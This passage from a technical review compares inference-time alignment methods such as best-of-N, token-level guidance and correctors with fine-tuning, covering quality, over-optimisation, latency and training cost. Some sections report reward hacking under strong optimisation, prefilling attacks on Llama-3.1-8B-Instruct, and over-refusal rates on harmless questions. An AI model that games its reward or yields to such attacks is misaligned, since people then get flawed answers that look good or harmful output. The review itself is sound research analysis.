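Ji and colleagues propose training the stronger model on corrected answers, so that the corrector doesn't have to run for every user. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers improved helpfulness and harmlessness for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO on the same kind of data made the 7B model safer but much less helpful. This approach may also have a limit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its probabilistic assumptions,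 training on refined labels leaves an error that an ideal but computationally impractical method would avoid.

### Letting the base model revise its own response

If a weak corrector limits the result, a developer can leave the rewriting to the base model and use a second model only for feedback. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ordinary reward model. The base model writes five responses, and the reward model scores them. The base model then explains why the best response is better than the worst, turns the explanation into instructions for improvement, and writes five new responses. After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring of the 15 responses.

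Like a corrector, test-time preference optimisation (TPO) is portable and needs only text from the base model. It was applied to Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had received no preference training. TPO raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 61.8% to 71.2% and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult instructions, from 44.1% to 69.7%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 40.5%, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.0%, so longer responses probably account for much of the raw gain.

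Selecting the best of 15 responses would produce part of this improvement without any revision. Li and colleagues therefore compared TPO with best-of-N sampling. TPO won 65% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. A version that revised the best response without seeing the worst improved less, and it barely helped models that already had preference training. The contrast between good and bad responses thus gave the base model information that it didn't get from the good response alone.

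*RefineBench* (2025) points to the same bottleneck. Over five rounds of revision without guidance, the scores of leading commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 percentage points. When told what to fix, most of the commercial models and of the open models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90%. A small model can learn to supply such guidance. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic for how much its criticism improves the revised answer. Compared with revising without criticism, Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better with these critics and worse with critics trained by a different method.

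The more recent *Textual Self-Attention Network* (2025) has the base model weigh several candidate responses and combine their strengths, whereas TPO compares only the best and the worst. The paper reports better results after three rounds than the previous best test-time method.

These methods require a base model that can interpret criticism and revise its responses accordingly. When Li and colleagues applied TPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward fell with each round. A separate corrector is therefore most useful for small base models, which gained the most from DiffPO. A strong base model can often benefit more from feedback than from a weaker model's rewrite.

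## Quality compared with fine-tuning

In published comparisons, best-of-N and blockwise selection often match fine-tuned models in response quality, while token-level guidance more often falls short. These results depend heavily on how researchers measured quality and how well they trained the fine-tuned models.

### What each measure can miss

The simplest measure is the average reward of a method's responses. If the same reward model guided and graded the responses, a high average shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would prefer the result. A separate grader, like the one Rashid and colleagues used for PARGS, is more reliable, although two reward models trained on similar preferences can make the same errors.

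Average reward also doesn't measure how far a method moved from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues run each method at several strengths and plot reward or win rate against KL divergence, so the better method is the one with the higher reward or win rate at the same divergence. They treat divergence as a proxy for lost abilities and for overfitting to the reward, and they focus on values below 10 because overfitting becomes severe beyond that. The proxy is rough, since a harmless change of tone can increase divergence as much as a new tendency to invent facts.

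A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and errors by the judge, usually another language model, pull it towards 50%. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that matched human preferences about 77% of the time, and notes that human raters often agree with one another less than that. If such a judge made its mistakes at random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 55%.

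Judges can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, GPT-4o-mini rated responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, but its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two models trained to score these qualities. GPT-4o-mini's ratings therefore seem to reflect one general impression of quality, which makes them a poor test of whether a method trades helpfulness for safety.

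Length is another common problem, because judges tend to prefer longer responses. When Mudgal and colleagues guided a model towards helpfulness and harmlessness, its responses grew longer. Adding a length penalty kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as those of the reference model. This correction can reverse a ranking. In the DiffPO experiments by Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-SFT had a raw win rate of 41.0% with SimPO and 32.3% with best-of-4. With length controlled, the win rate was 32.3% with SimPO and 35.1% with best-of-4. Length control doesn't correct for formatting, a confident tone or other features that may impress a judge.

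### Blockwise selection against PPO, DPO and IPO

Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding on a small model, PaLM 2-XXS, with several versions of the same model fine-tuned using PPO, DPO or identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO is related to DPO but has stronger safeguards against degenerate solutions. For DPO and IPO, the model being trained wrote new pairs of responses and the reward model ranked them, which is a stronger baseline than training on a fixed dataset.

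| Task | Fine-tuned rivals | Blockwise CD-Q against fine-tuning | Blockwise CD-Q against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | PPO, DPO, IPO | Better | About equal, with 6 samples instead of 50 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PPO, DPO, IPO | Better | Worse |
| Summaries | IPO | Better | Worse |

Token-level controlled decoding also beat the fine-tuned models on length, but improved little on them in helpfulness and harmlessness. Length is an unusually easy reward, which Mudgal and colleagues chose because it has no noise and a method cannot overfit to it. The length result therefore shows that blockwise selection optimises efficiently, but not that it produces better responses.

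Choosing repeatedly reduces the number of samples from 50 to 6. Best-of-50 moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 2.93, and each choice among six blocks adds at most 0.96. Three such choices therefore allow about as much movement as one choice among 50 complete responses.

Three features of this comparison could make it unfair. The least worrying is how the KL divergence is calculated. For PPO, DPO and IPO, Mudgal and colleagues use the models' probabilities to calculate it. For blockwise selection, they use an upper bound, which is the best-of-N bound multiplied by the average number of blocks. The true divergence can only be lower, so the plots understate how well blockwise selection does. The plots also show divergence over whole responses, which PPO, DPO and IPO directly trade against reward but controlled decoding does not.

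A more serious concern is that the fine-tuned models wrote one response each, while controlled decoding sampled several candidates for every block. Mudgal and colleagues therefore applied best-of-N to the DPO model with the same number of samples. On the length task, controlled decoding still won with 4, 8 and 16 samples, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They did not run this test on helpfulness and harmlessness with the untuned base model, so the advantage of controlling that model over DPO with equal sampling is established only for length.

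The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Best-of-N is already close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence. Each response has a score u, the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. For the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, the average of u is N/(N + 1). If the reward model is the judge, this average is also the win rate against the base model. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.64, and no policy with the same divergence can win more than about 80.4%.

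Fine-tuning can approach this limit if the training reward suits the measure. Balashankar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with u, which they estimated by comparing each response with 100 responses from the base model. PPO with this calibrated reward came close to best-of-N and performed about as well as GRPO. Calibration probably helps because raw rewards vary more on some prompts than on others, and PPO changes the model most on those prompts, whereas a win rate counts every prompt equally. Part of controlled decoding's lead over PPO therefore probably comes from training PPO on raw rewards, and a current fine-tuning method would be harder to beat.

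### Token-level guidance against PPO and DPO

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with other methods on three tasks. The table shows the average reward over 100 prompts, and rewards are comparable only within a column. The standard errors are mostly 0.2 to 0.3 for summaries and dialogue, and about 0.1 for UltraFeedback.

| Method | Summaries (GPT2-large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | UltraFeedback (Zephyr-7B) |
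|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

On summaries, PARGS's average reward came within 0.05 of PPO's and far exceeded DPO's. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to PPO in 56% of comparisons and to DPO in 59%. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of about ten points, so neither shows a clear preference. In dialogue, DPO's average reward was only 0.09 higher than PARGS's, but GPT-4 preferred DPO in 59% of comparisons and PARGS in 27%, so a small difference in reward can accompany a large difference in win rate.

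The results suggest that the DPO baseline was weak. On UltraFeedback, the DPO model scored below the untuned model without guidance. On summaries, DPO and PPO scored 1.6 points apart, although they aim for the same optimum. In a human evaluation of only 20 UltraFeedback comparisons, PARGS beat DPO in 60% and tied in 25%. These results show that PARGS can beat a particular DPO model, which is much weaker evidence than beating a well-tuned one.

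Rashid and colleagues also checked whether guidance made responses more alike. They generated ten responses to each of 50 prompts and measured the overlap in wording between them. The overlap was 0.203 for PARGS, 0.206 for DPO and 0.230 without guidance, so neither method reduced variety by this measure.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) reports a larger and more recent test. LARA scores each response by r − μc, where r is a reward for helpfulness and c is a cost for harm. It chooses the weight μ using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, so that the expected cost stays within a limit. The fine-tuned baselines were Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with the same kind of limit, and SafeDPO, a version of DPO for this problem.

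Separate reward and cost models scored the responses of Llama-3.2-3B to 1,024 prompts. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N with the calibrated μ was more helpful than SafeDPO and nearly as harmless. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q were more harmless but less helpful than the model before preference tuning. GPT-4o-mini's ratings gave a broadly similar ranking.

This is the stronger evidence because it uses ten times as many prompts and includes a fine-tuned model that clearly works. However, CD-Q and SafeDPO had no public code, so the comparison used reimplementations of both, and other implementations might rank differently. A better guide can come closer to fine-tuning, as GenARM did with a 70B model.

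LARA's results also show the limits of selection. With best-of-20, raising the weight μ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average cost from −3.5 to −4.1. Raising μ to 17 lowered the cost only to −4.5, and no value of μ could lower it to −5. Selection can't return anything safer than the safest of the base model's 20 responses. Fine-tuning can make a rare safe response far more than 20 times as likely, although this requires moving further from the base model.

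### Correction against DPO and SimPO

DiffPO appears to beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 22.1 (20.8) | 36.8 (42.1) | 20.2 (17.2) | 32.8 (34.9) |
| DPO | 29.8 (36.8) | 47.2 (53.6) | 31.3 (32.7) | 35.6 (37.7) |
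| SimPO | 32.3 (41.0) | 52.6 (58.3) | 31.2 (33.7) | 35.8 (40.2) |
| ARGS | 9.1 (14.0) | 31.8 (34.7) | 11.1 (14.0) | 26.6 (29.7) |
| Best-of-4 | 35.1 (32.3) | 45.1 (49.9) | 33.4 (27.7) | 34.8 (39.2) |
| DiffPO-8B | 36.2 (41.0) | 36.4 (41.0) | 34.4 (40.1) | 35.9 (40.7) |
| DiffPO-9B | 49.7 (54.2) | 55.8 (61.9) | 49.0 (52.9) | 56.2 (61.7) |

With length controlled, DiffPO-9B beats DPO and SimPO on all four base models. But its backbone, Gemma-2-9B-it, is probably stronger than any of the models it corrects, so the result doesn't show that correction works better than fine-tuning. DiffPO-8B allows a fairer comparison because its backbone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is also one of the base models. Fine-tuning that model raised its score to 47.2% with DPO and 52.6% with SimPO, while correcting its responses with DiffPO-8B gave a score of 36.4%. For a developer who has only this 8B model, fine-tuning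 is clearly better.

DiffPO-8B beats DPO and SimPO on the two SFT models. However, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 36.8% on its own, so a developer could do slightly better by using it instead of the SFT model. Meta's training of the Instruct model evidently achieved more than DPO or SimPO did on the SFT version.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench rose from 6.78 to 7.87 when Chen and colleagues raised the response limit from 256 to 512 tokens. DiffPO-8B raised the model's score by 0.24 at 256 tokens but lowered it by 0.12 at 512. DiffPO-9B improved the score at every length they tested, up to 2,048 tokens. They did not report results for DPO and SimPO at longer lengths, so these methods might do better against DiffPO when responses can exceed 256 tokens.

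On HH-RLHF, the DPO and SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.74 and 0.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.72 for DiffPO-9B. DiffPO-9B scored higher for harmlessness, with 0.98 against 0.92 for both fine-tuned versions. The grader was also used to select DiffPO's training targets, so its scores are probably biased toward DiffPO. This makes the fine-tuned models' lead in helpfulness more convincing than DiffPO's lead in harmlessness.

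Best-of-4 is a simpler alternative to correction. With length controlled, it beat DPO and SimPO on both SFT models and came within about a point of them on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It lost to both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ARGS scored below the unmodified model every time, which is consistent with LARA's finding that token-level guidance can make responses less helpful.

### Guiding a base model instead of tuning it

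More recent work suggests that token-level guidance does better when it leaves most tokens alone. Hu and colleagues apply their value function only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when many tokens are plausible. Across models and tasks, an entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best.

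Hu and colleagues guided base models, which had received no post-training, and compared them with the official Instruct versions on benchmarks of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Qwen3 base models matched or beat their Instruct versions on most benchmarks with guidance on only 20 to 40% of tokens. Llama 3 base models matched their Instruct versions on harmlessness but scored lower on helpfulness and honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' less fluent writing. Guidance on about 20% of tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8.

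As in the earlier transfer tests, a small value function could guide larger models. Hu and colleagues used a 4B value model to guide Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and reported strong results with even fewer guided tokens.

The comparison with Instruct models favours guidance. The reward models used for training and grading are different but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so they probably score many responses similarly. Guidance was therefore optimised for something close to the grade, whereas the official Instruct models were not, and they were also trained for mathematics, coding and many other skills. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's judgements agreed on the relative performance of sparse guidance, guidance at every token and search. A fair test against fine-tuning would tune the same base model with the same reward and then use an unrelated judge. The largest guided model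 had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models companies now deploy.

### When stronger optimisation makes responses worse

Any method that optimizes an imperfect reward, including fine-tuning, can optimize it so strongly that quality falls. As an artificial example with best-of-N, suppose that 1% of a base model's responses are worthless but get the reward model's highest scores. The reward model grades all other responses correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average quality is about 0.50 for a single response, 0.77 for best-of-4 and 0.82 for best-of-10. It then falls to 0.52 for best-of-64, which returns a worthless response almost half the time. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the drop in quality.

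A larger λ carries the same risk, without best-of-N's cap on how much more likely a flawed response can become.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) found this pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As N increased from 2 to 48, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. A response with fluent but incorrect reasoning can score highly, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

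GGRO, the paper's own method, instead uses the gradient of the reward when the base model is uncertain, to choose a token that should increase the reward. The base model then continues from that token. GGRO repeats this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. Accuracy rose steadily up to eight repetitions, the most in that test, but the reward levelled off, so GGRO may not have optimised hard enough to show a decline in accuracy.

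In the main experiment, GGRO scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64 and 44.1% for the model alone. Best-of-N accuracy had started to fall by 48 samples, so a smaller N might have been a stronger baseline. The paper compares GGRO with other inference-time methods but not with PPO or DPO.

Token-level guidance also gives worse results when it is too strong. With ten candidate tokens, raising the guidance strength λ from 2 to 2.5 lowered the average reward of Rashid and colleagues' summaries from 3.88 to 2.65. Hu and colleagues found that stronger guidance at every token lowered the quality of two Qwen3 models' answers to general instructions. Guiding only the uncertain tokens let them use a larger λ and get better results.

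These declines may have a different cause from the one in best-of-N. If the scores for unfinished responses are wrong, stronger guidance can lower even the reward it is meant to raise, as happened with ARGS. Developers can check for this by grading complete responses with the reward model they are optimising. If its score rises while independent measures fall, the guidance is overfitting to the reward, but if its score falls too, the guidance is not working properly.

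Fine-tuning can overfit in the same way, although a better-prepared reward helps. Balashankar and colleagues found that their calibrated reward reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. To correct over-optimisation, a developer can lower N or λ immediately, but must retrain a fine-tuned model or return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Combining fine-tuning with inference-time methods

Developers can combine fine-tuning with inference-time guidance. Mudgal and colleagues got their best overall trade-off between win rate and KL divergence by applying blockwise selection to a DPO model. At larger divergences, the combination did slightly better than blockwise selection alone.

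That narrow lead is doubtful, because the total divergence seems to have been calculated by adding DPO's divergence to the bound for selection. Selection favours the same high-reward responses that DPO has already made more likely, so the sum can be too low. Suppose a base model writes a good response half the time, DPO raises this to 73%, and choosing the better of two responses raises it to 93%. The final divergence from the base model is 0.43, but adding 0.11 for DPO and the bound of 0.19 for selection gives only 0.30.

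Correction and fine-tuning overlap more. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 when Chen and colleagues used DiffPO-9B with models already fine-tuned with DPO or SimPO.

| Base model | Tuning | Without DiffPO-9B | With DiffPO-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | None | 22.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | DPO | 29.8 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | SimPO | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 36.8 | 55.8 |
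| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 47.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 52.6 | 59.7 |

Tuning a model before correcting it always gave a better result than correction alone, but after correction only about 60% of the gain from tuning remained for the SFT model and about a quarter for the Instruct model. On HH-RLHF, the corrector also lowered the helpfulness scores of the two tuned Instruct models, from 0.74 to 0.72 with DPO and from 0.75 to 0.72 with SimPO.

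GGRO's results are also evidence for combining the approaches, because the models it guided had already received extensive post-training. One test used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. These attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. In a separate test, the model refused 6.0% of harmless questions alone, 0.4% with best-of-64 and 3.6% with GGRO. With a 3B model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced successful attacks only from 67.8% to 59.4%. Hu and colleagues also improved models that had already received post-training, but by less than they improved base models.

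Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for later selection among its responses. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the quality of a single response, which is not the best target when the model will answer several times and only the best answer will be kept. Suppose one model always writes responses of quality 0.7, while another writes responses of quality 1 with probability 0.4 and quality 0.3 otherwise. The first is better on average, at 0.7 against 0.58, but with best-of-4 the second has an expected quality of 0.91, while the first stays at 0.7.

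Balashankar and colleagues account for this by changing the reward during fine-tuning. They train the model to maximise exp(10u), where u is the share of base-model responses that a given response beats. Moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top then counts about 55 times as much as moving it from the 50th percentile to the 60th. When both models used best-of-4, the tuned model's win rate against the base model was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and 8% higher on summaries than with the best existing fine-tuning methods.

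The same idea can protect against attackers who repeat a question until they get a harmful answer. The worst response matters most in that case, so Balashankar and colleagues used a reward that gives the most weight to improving the lowest-ranked responses. When they compared the worst of several responses from each model, the tuned model's win rate on harmlessness was up to 5% higher than with the best existing method.

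## Latency, throughput and total cost

A fine-tuned model runs as fast as the model it came from, because tuning changes its weights but not its size. Every inference-time method adds work to each response, and the stage at which that work happens matters as much as the amount. Users notice the time to first token (the wait before any text appears) and the total response time. Operators also care about throughput and the cost of memory and training.

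Latency and throughput can change separately. A language model processes the prompt in one pass and then needs another pass for each new token. When a GPU serves a single user, it spends most of each pass moving weights from memory, so it can generate the eight responses for best-of-8 in parallel in little more time than one. On a busy server, the seven extra responses take the place of other users' responses. Best-of-8 can therefore leave generation time almost unchanged while cutting request throughput to an eighth.

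The table applies this to a 500-token response from a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token. The inputs are illustrative. The scorer in the second row adds 10 milliseconds per token, and the corrector is as fast as the base model. The table excludes the time needed to read prompts and score finished text.

| Method | First text appears | Response complete | Relative throughput | Extra memory |
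|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.02 s | 10 s | 1 | None |
| Token-level guidance | 0.03 s | 15 s | About 2/3 | Scorer |
| Blockwise selection, 8 blocks of 32 tokens | 0.64 s | 10 s | 1/8 | Scorer and 8 partial responses |
| Best-of-8 | 10 s | 10 s | 1/8 | Reward model and 8 responses |
| Corrector | 10 s | 20 s | 1/2 | Corrector |

Mudgal and colleagues point out that blockwise selection has about the same throughput as best-of-N with the same number of candidates, but the user waits only for the first block, so long responses can be streamed. Shorter blocks reduce the wait, but generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence in their tests. Very long blocks remove the latency advantage. At 20 milliseconds per token, each 4,096-token block in Value-Guided Search would take 82 seconds. Beam search is also harder to stream, since a partial response that scores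 lower after the first block may still lead to the final response.

A corrector's computational overhead depends on its size relative to the base model. Aligner's 2B corrector adds about 3% to the computation of a 70B model. A 9B corrector attached to a 1B model makes the total computation about ten times as large, even with ordinary decoding.

### Ten scorer calls per token, or one

Rashid and colleagues estimate the cost of PARGS in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a model performs. A model with N parameters, not counting its embeddings, needs about 2N operations per token, and N is roughly 12 × layers × width². PARGS runs the base model once per token and the reward model ten times, once for each candidate, so

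overhead = 10 × N(reward model) / N(base model)

The reward model, DeBERTa-v3-large, has 24 layers of width 1,024, which gives 302 million parameters. GPT2-large has 708 million by the same formula, so token-level guidance adds 4.3 times the base model's own computation. For Llama-2-7B, which has 6.4 billion, this overhead falls to 0.47 times. Best-of-10 has an overhead of 9 times with any base model, because it generates nine extra responses. On these figures, token-level guidance requires much less computation than best-of-10 when the reward model is small.

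The estimate assumes that scoring a candidate takes only one token's worth of computation. This is true of a reward model that processes text from left to right, because it can store and reuse its calculations for the prefix. But DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so a new token changes its calculations for all the earlier ones, and it has to process the whole text again for every candidate. With 200 tokens of prompt and response, the overhead on Llama-2-7B would be about 94 instead of 0.47. A GPU can do much of this work in parallel, so the delay would increase less than the computation, but PARGS would no longer need less computation than best-of-10.

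FaRMA avoids repeated calls by scoring every possible next token at once. Rashid and colleagues measured total generation time in minutes, using a reward model as large as the base model.

| Task | No guidance | DPO | ARGS | PARGS | Controlled decoding | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (100 prompts) | 2 | 2 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 5 |
| Dialogue (50 prompts) | 2 | 2 | 26 | 31 | 27 | 5 |
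| UltraFeedback (50 prompts) | 5 | 5 | 48 | – | – | 11 |

On summaries, earlier token-level methods averaged 19.4 seconds per response, and FaRMA averaged 2.99 seconds. The number of model passes predicts most of this difference. The earlier methods need one base-model pass and ten scorer passes, so they should take about 11 times as long as generation without guidance, and they took 10 to 16 times as long. FaRMA needs two passes and took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as generation without guidance. Using a scorer half the size of the base model reduced the dialogue time to 3 minutes, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41.

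Controlled decoding was slow because this implementation called the scorer ten times per token. Mudgal and colleagues describe a scorer that needs only one call per token. Guides made of token probabilities, such as GenARM, share this advantage. A 7B guide adds about 10% to the computation of a 70B model, and a tuned and untuned 7B pair adds about 20%. These guides can also run at the same time as the base model, whereas PARGS has to wait for the base model to propose candidates.

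Rashid and colleagues also timed CARDS, which resamples short segments of text until their reward reaches a threshold. CARDS made 33 reward-model calls and 305 base-model calls per summary, while FaRMA made 53 of each. Raising the CARDS threshold from 2.08 to 8.5 increased the average reward from 1.73 to 2.60 and the time for 100 summaries from 17 to 78 minutes. A method like this has no fixed response time, because a prompt can take many attempts if the base model rarely does well on it.

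### The speed of DiffPO

Chen and colleagues present DiffPO as a way to avoid "the time latency associated with token-level generation". In their illustrative example, DiffPO corrects a sentence in 3 passes, while a corrector that writes one token at a time needs 11. These counts are not measurements, and a pass that updates every position takes more computation than one that adds a single token.

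Their timings suggest the opposite. They divided each draft into blocks and had DiffPO-8B correct the blocks in order, updating all positions within a block in parallel. Drafts had at most 256 tokens, so with a block size of 256 the whole draft is updated in parallel. The base model was Llama-3-8B-SFT.

| Block size | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Time | MT-Bench score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.5 | 3,712 s | 6.86 | 1,080 s |
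| 32 | 33.5 | 3,471 s | 6.96 | 1,012 s |
| 64 | 33.5 | 4,614 s | 6.84 | 1,390 s |
| 128 | 33.0 | 5,510 s | 6.81 | 1,520 s |
| 256 | 36.2 | 7,520 s | 6.77 | 1,937 s |

Fully parallel decoding was the slowest setting on both benchmarks and on HH-RLHF. On AlpacaEval it took 9.3 seconds per prompt, compared with 4.3 seconds with blocks of 32. This is probably because decoding a large block wastes many passes updating later positions based on text that is still changing.

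The main reported score and the best speed therefore come from different block sizes. Blocks of 32 kept about 80% of the improvement that blocks of 256 made over the base model's 22.1, but their score of 33.5 is below the 35.1 that best-of-4 achieved on the same model. The main results also mix the two settings, pairing 36.2 on AlpacaEval, which matches blocks of 256, with 6.96 on MT-Bench, which matches blocks of 32, although the paper gives 256 as the block size for all of them.

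The table has no row for a block size of one, which would be ordinary left-to-right decoding. Without that baseline, the gain from small blocks over large ones doesn't show that parallel correction is faster than having the same 8B model write the response normally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra model adds latency and that the larger, better correctors cost more to deploy.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

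Guiding only some tokens saves compute because the scorer doesn't run at the other steps. Hu and colleagues calculate that guiding every token with ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model takes about ten times as much compute as normal generation, while guiding 20% of tokens takes about twice as much. Best-of-8 usually gives similar quality but takes eight times as much compute as normal generation, so they conclude that sparse guidance cuts compute by a factor of four.

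This count leaves out the base model's own pass, which would make the comparison 3 to 8, a factor of 2.7. It also leaves out scoring the eight complete responses, which takes about as much computation as writing them when the value model is this large. These omissions shift the ratio in opposite directions, so a factor of four is a reasonable rough figure.

Hu and colleagues also timed best-of-N with and without sparse guidance on an H200 GPU, choosing settings that gave similar quality.

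| Base model | Best-of-N | With sparse guidance | Memory, best-of-N | Memory with sparse guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s | 10.7 s | 4.2 GB | 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s | 9.1 s | 8.6 GB | 19.7 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.0 GB | 14.6 GB |

Generation with the value model was 5 to 19 times faster than best-of-N, but memory use more than doubled because the value model must stay loaded beside the base model. The speed-up depends on the quality level chosen for the comparison, since best-of-N needs many more samples for each further gain in quality. The tests used a batch size of one. If the system generated the N candidates one after another, running them in parallel would make best-of-N respond much faster, though the total computation would stay the same.

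### Drafting ahead and rejecting early

Speculative decoding speeds up ordinary generation without changing its output distribution. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in a single pass. The system keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft). At the first rejection it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the rest of the draft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual speed-up at two to three times and gives the expected number of tokens per target-model pass as

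(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

where k is the number of drafted tokens and α is the chance of accepting each one. With k = 5 and α = 0.8, this comes to 3.7 tokens. (The guide prints 3.4, which is the value for k = 4.)

Token-level guidance makes speculative decoding harder in two ways. The target is now the guided distribution, so the system needs scores as well as probabilities at every drafted position. A scorer like FaRMA's can supply them in one pass over the draft, but PARGS would have to score ten candidates at each of up to six positions. The draft model is also unguided, so the target rejects more of its tokens. If the acceptance rate α falls from 0.8 to 0.6, each pass yields 2.4 tokens on average instead of 3.7. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) notes that existing speculative methods assume an unaligned draft model, and builds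 preference alignment into the draft-and-verify process.

Geuter and colleagues apply the idea to selection instead. A small model writes the candidates, and softened best-of-N chooses among them in a way that provably approximates the large model's optimal policy. On reasoning benchmarks, the method was more accurate than softened best-of-N with the small model alone, and in some settings more accurate than the same procedure with the large model. It reduced end-to-end latency by up to 28%, a speed-up of at most 1.4 times, which is well short of what speculative decoding achieves without rewards.

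Early rejection saves computation by abandoning weak candidates before they are complete. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) starts generating many responses, scores them partway through and drops the lowest-scoring ones. It sets the cut-off points according to the available GPU memory, which fills up as the responses grow. If a system starts 64 responses of 500 tokens and drops three quarters of them after 100 tokens, it generates 12,800 tokens instead of 32,000, a saving of 60%.

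*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) does the same within each step of a beam search. After the first τ tokens of a step, it keeps the best N/M of N partial responses and expands each into M new ones. Short sequences need less memory, so the method uses a large batch for the first τ tokens and a smaller one to finish the step.

Both methods rely on partial scores to predict final ones, so they reintroduce some of the dependence on the base model that best-of-N avoids. Errors in these scores do less harm than errors in token-level guidance, because the best response only has to stay in, say, the top quarter, and the reward model still scores complete responses for the final selection.

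### Training costs

The case for guidance usually starts from the expense of fine-tuning. Rashid and colleagues note that PPO has to load two further models during training and DPO one, while training a reward model requires no others. Their own training times don't show the expected saving, however. Multiplying hours by the number of GPUs gives these totals:

| Task | GPU type | FaRMA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
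| Summaries | A40 | 4.7 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Dialogue | A40 | 7.3 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| UltraFeedback | A100 | 5.9 GPU-hours | 3.7 GPU-hours |

DPO was cheaper in every comparison, probably because it used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of updating all the weights. A scorer can use LoRA too. Hu and colleagues trained their value models this way in a few hours on a single H200, and used the same value model for both the base and Instruct versions of each language model.

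Guidance saves more training compute when the scorer is much smaller than the base model or when one scorer serves many models. Chen and colleagues trained each DiffPO corrector once, on eight A100 GPUs, regardless of how many base models it served. But training a shared guide can still take a lot of compute. The version of V0 used in V0.5 took about 5,120 GPU-hours.

### When guidance costs less than fine-tuning

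Suppose a developer has m base models and each answers q queries before its replacement. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning one model, V the cost of training a value function for one model (including its rollouts), G the cost of training a guide that works with all of them, and g the extra cost of guiding one response. Beyond the cost of ordinary generation, the totals are:

- Fine-tuning every model: m · F
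- One value function per model: m · (V + q · g)
- One shared guide: G + m · q · g

The following inputs are illustrative: F = 100 GPU-hours, V = 20, G = 40, and g = 1 GPU-second, which is also the cost of an ordinary response. With ten base models, the totals in GPU-hours are:

| Queries per model | Fine-tuning | One value function per model | One shared guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 228 | 68 |
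| 100,000 | 1,000 | 478 | 318 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,978 | 2,818 |
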